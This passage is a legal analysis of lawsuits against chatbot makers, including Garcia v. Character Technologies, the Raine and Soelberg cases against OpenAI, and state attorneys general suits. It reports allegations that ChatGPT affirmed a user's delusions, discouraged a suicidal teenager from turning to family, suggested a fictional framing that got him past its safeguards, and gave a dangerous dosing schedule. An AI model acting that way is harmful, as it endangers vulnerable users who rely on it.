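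The epilepsy claim has a clearer link between the output and the death, if the patient followed the schedule. A court would need to ask why she wanted to stop the medication, whether she had a doctor she could ask, and what information ChatGPT gave her about the danger. These facts also affect her share of the blame. She could fairly be expected to ask a pharmacist or doctor first, but not to work out whether a reduction over four weeks is safer than one over two.

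### Whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, in October 2024. She alleged that the app was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company asked the federal court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 the judge allowed most of it to continue.

A judge considering such a request assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. So the judge let Garcia try to prove her case without deciding whether the app had caused her son's death.

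Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the app as a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims because those claims concerned specific features of its design. The judge also let the negligence claim go ahead. Garcia had alleged that the company created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and under Florida law creating such a risk can be enough for a duty of care.

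The judge ruled that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In July 2025, the judge refused the company permission to appeal the order early.

The distinction between design and content helped Garcia, but it may work against someone who sues over bad advice. A claim that an app failed to check a child's age is about design, while a claim that the chatbot wrote "once a day" is about the content of an answer, which a court might decide product liability does not cover. The methotrexate patient would therefore do better to complain that the assistant answered questions about doses without consulting an approved list of medicines. That claim would involve the same injury and evidence, but it would be about how the developer built the assistant.

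American courts have disagreed about similar arguments over social media. The National Law Review contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California state court dismissed a negligent design claim because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. A federal court considered whether each disputed function was a product and refused to classify whole platforms either way. The federal court's approach suits chatbots better, since the same assistant may have a faulty crisis alert and a sound dose checker.

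Garcia's case did not depend on whether her son could tell true answers from false ones, because a companion chatbot might harm a child who confides in it more than in anyone else, even if it says nothing inaccurate. The judge did not need to decide how well a 14-year-old could evaluate the chatbot's messages, and the order contains no standard for deciding that.

### The Character.AI settlements and bankruptcy

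Court filings on 7 January 2026 showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle several lawsuits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Garcia's lawsuit was one of five that Character Technologies agreed to settle. The parties did not publish the terms.

The settlement means that no appeals court will decide in *Garcia* whether a chatbot is a product. It is also weak evidence of how strong the claims were. Suppose a family has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. On average, the family would gain $3 million from a trial after costs and the company would lose $5 million, so both would be better off settling for any amount in between. If the family's chance of winning were 70%, the range would be $6 million to $8 million. Someone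 who doesn't know the amount can't tell a strong claim from a weak one. A company may also pay more to avoid publicity or to keep its internal documents out of court.

Lawsuits can change a product before any court reaches a verdict. The company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Fortune (2026) noted that these changes might also protect it from further legal action. The changes suggest that the company could restrict risky conversations once it had a strong enough reason, but they don't show that earlier restrictions would have saved any particular child.

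In August 2026, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) filed another claim, suing Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in California over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health. Law firms are now building practices around suicides linked to AI, according to a commentary by AEI, an American think tank, which is one reason to expect more claims.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company had assets of $50 million to $100 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property. The company hoped to find a buyer by the end of the year and said it would otherwise wind the platform down.

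Character.AI cited potential liabilities from litigation, its dealings with regulators and its high costs as reasons for its bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But it would have needed new money or much lower costs even if nobody had sued it. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing power, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

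The bankruptcy makes things harder for families with unresolved claims. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid injury claims usually share whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The pause does not automatically protect other defendants, so the families in the August lawsuit may still be able to pursue Google and the founders. They would have to show that those defendants were themselves responsible, which may be harder than proving a claim against the company that ran the app.

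### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The largest group of private claims is now in San Francisco. On 3 February, San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve lawsuits from four California counties as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination lets one judge handle the shared preparation for trial, but it does not merge the claims or decide whether any of them is sound.

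The court paused all the cases until a judge was assigned, which blocked further disputes over whether the claims were legally adequate. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases. The father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, opposed it, as did the bank handling the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Neither needed coordination to bring their claim, and a family with an early case may reasonably fear having to wait for later ones.

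The people who asked for coordination argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that makes it dangerous: it remembers intimate details, has a humanlike manner, tends to affirm what users feel and is constantly available. They also say that OpenAI tested it too little and failed to warn the public. They claim the chatbot can cause psychosis in "unsuspecting users" and often fails to detect signs of distress. So they ask the court to assume that users cannot be relied on to recognise how the chatbot is affecting them, and that OpenAI should have designed it with this in mind.

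OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", much as Character Technologies described its app. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims may fail, but the families could still argue that OpenAI was careless.

If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, California law offers two ways to prove that its design was defective. A jury can ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way, or it can weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

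The consumer expectations test suits people who could not evaluate an output, because the jury asks what ordinary people expect of the product, not whether the user should have spotted the danger. However, it may be hard to say what ordinary people expect of a chatbot during months of conversation about suicide. A California court could decide that the question is too technical for this test and apply the risk-benefit test instead.

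The National Law Review raises another difficulty for these claims. Claimants who say a design was faulty often propose a better one, but nobody can point to the line of code that made a language model write a particular sentence. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. This is a good objection to a claim that OpenAI should have removed one specific sentence, but it is much less persuasive against a claim that ChatGPT should have ended a conversation, turned off its memory or contacted a crisis service, because engineers can add and test those ordinary features.

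Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the families suing OpenAI, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father believes ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. His father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. The repetition may show what the conversations focused on, but a court would need other evidence to decide whether they led to Mathias's death. When KQED published its report on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

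### Misuse, terms of use and causation

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, which include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their son over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer that November, relying on three defences that are likely to come up in most claims of this kind. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it still allows all three defences.

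#### Misuse

OpenAI argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safety measures. The family alleges that he did so by presenting his questions as research for a story, after ChatGPT suggested that it could discuss the subject for that purpose.

Manufacturers in California remain responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee. A ladder company should expect people to stand on the top step, but perhaps not to use the ladder as a bridge between two roofs. Chatbot users have presented dangerous questions as fiction since the first models appeared, so OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the method was unforeseeable. A jury could still find Raine partly at fault, but it would need to consider his age and state of mind.

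#### Terms of use

OpenAI also pointed to its terms, which assigned responsibility to users by contract. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, and had users agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

The terms are weak evidence that Raine could judge what he was reading. A teenager may click "agree" without reading several thousand words, and the law usually lets minors cancel their contracts. A ban on discussing self-harm is also an odd way to protect users, because those most likely to break it are the ones who most need help. The terms might be stronger evidence against an adult business user who had a lawyer review them.

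#### Causation

Finally, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

The number of referrals can support either side. OpenAI can say that it repeatedly offered the right help and that Raine did not take it. His parents can reply that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and still continued the conversation. A jury would learn more from the order of the messages than from the total, because the order shows whether the system ended the conversation after a referral or went on to give the information the user had asked for.

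The family must show that ChatGPT was a substantial cause of the death, but not that it was the only cause. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act and so have not held careless defendants legally responsible for the death. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant caused the mental condition that led to the suicide or was responsible for looking after the person.

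OpenAI could also cite a 1988 case about a young man who killed himself after counselling from pastors. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not professional therapists had no legal duty to refer him to one. The comparison has some force, since ChatGPT is not a therapist either. But courts would have good reason to expect more from OpenAI than from a pastor, because a company can design its product, test it on millions of conversations and choose how it responds when someone mentions suicide.

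### When the victim never used the chatbot

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief that his family was spying on him, told him he was not crazy and persuaded him that his mother wanted to kill him. Adams had no chance to evaluate the messages that her family's lawyers blame for her death. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate is also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

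The son's estate filed *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court, while the mother's estate's case is part of the coordinated state proceedings in San Francisco. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the state case covered the same events, and the judge refused on 13 April 2026. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing the son's estate, calls this the denial of a motion to dismiss. That is technically accurate, but the judge decided only that the federal court should hear the case, not whether the claim had merit.

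In Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge explains that encouraging delusions in a way that leads to suicide is not necessarily the same as encouraging them in a way that leads to violence against someone else. OpenAI's duty to warn would also depend on what it knew or should have known about each risk. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger to Soelberg but not to his mother. The opposite result is also possible if the messages named her as his enemy.

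Soelberg was the chatbot's user, and his estate says that illness prevented him from seeing through its answers. Adams, by contrast, did not agree to any terms of use or see any warning. Nobody could call her careless for trusting an output, so the usual argument for user responsibility is no reason to reduce her estate's damages.

OpenAI can, however, argue that Soelberg, the user who killed Adams, shares the fault. California lets a jury divide responsibility for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a mother's company, among everyone at fault. If a jury valued those losses at $5 million and assigned 80% of the fault to Soelberg, OpenAI might owe $1 million. Adams's family would then receive less money because Soelberg was seriously ill and violent, even though Adams had no control over either.

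A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In another filing, covered by Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The gunman may have understood ChatGPT's output. If so, the court has to decide whether OpenAI should have recognised a danger to strangers, rather than whether he was able to judge the output.

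### The state attorneys general's lawsuits

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports the main accusation, that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. The states also object to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida filed a similar lawsuit in June.

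A state that enforces a law against misleading consumers avoids some of the difficulty over causation. It usually doesn't have to prove that a particular customer relied on a false claim and was injured as a result. It can compare what the company told the public with what the company knew.

OpenAI wants users to remember that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the states say that its marketing encourages people to trust it. How closely someone should check a product depends partly on how the seller describes it. If a shop advertises a ladder as safe for two people, it can't reasonably blame two customers for standing on it together. Similarly, an accurate warning in the terms may not correct a misleading impression that the company created in public.

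The argument is limited because a company can truthfully call a product reliable if it is right far more often than wrong, and few people think "reliable" means perfect. The states' case would be much stronger if OpenAI's internal tests had shown a serious problem in a particular area, such as medical advice, while the company told the public the product was safe.

Even if the states win, injured people may still need to bring their own claims. The courts could also disagree, since nine states now have similar cases against OpenAI under different laws. The company might then have to follow the strictest order everywhere or design different versions of ChatGPT for different states.

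### What a first verdict would establish

A jury in San Francisco might hear *Raine* or another of the coordinated cases first. If it finds for the family, it will be deciding that OpenAI was responsible for one death, based on evidence about one person and one version of ChatGPT. That decision will not bind courts in other states or juries in the other coordinated cases. Later families might persuade a judge to bar OpenAI from disputing an issue it has already lost, but judges are cautious about this when the facts differ or juries might reach different results.

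A verdict would still have practical effects. Lawyers in the other cases would learn which evidence a jury believed and how much it awarded, and would adjust their settlement offers. If the evidence became public, regulators and developers could learn what OpenAI had tested and when. A large award might lead insurers to demand better safeguards.

A verdict for OpenAI would also be easy to misread. If the jury answered separate questions about defect and causation, it could find that ChatGPT's design was defective but that the defect did not cause the death. OpenAI would then owe nothing. A general verdict would not show which part of the claim had failed, and newspapers could report the same result as proof that chatbots are safe.

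An appeal court's judgment would resolve more, because it could decide for all of California whether a chatbot is a product and whether its developer owes users a duty of care. That judgment would probably come at least a year after the verdict, and the parties could settle before then, as they did in *Garcia*. The chatbot at issue would by then be several generations old. Courts could still apply the rule to newer models, but they would need new evidence about how those models behave.

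The suicide cases would not fully resolve the methotrexate patient's question, because they mostly concern a relationship that developed over months, not one wrong answer to a medical question. The epilepsy claim is closest to the patient's situation. If it reaches trial, a jury may have to decide whether an ordinary person should have doubted a neat schedule of decreasing doses, and what OpenAI could have done to stop ChatGPT from writing it.
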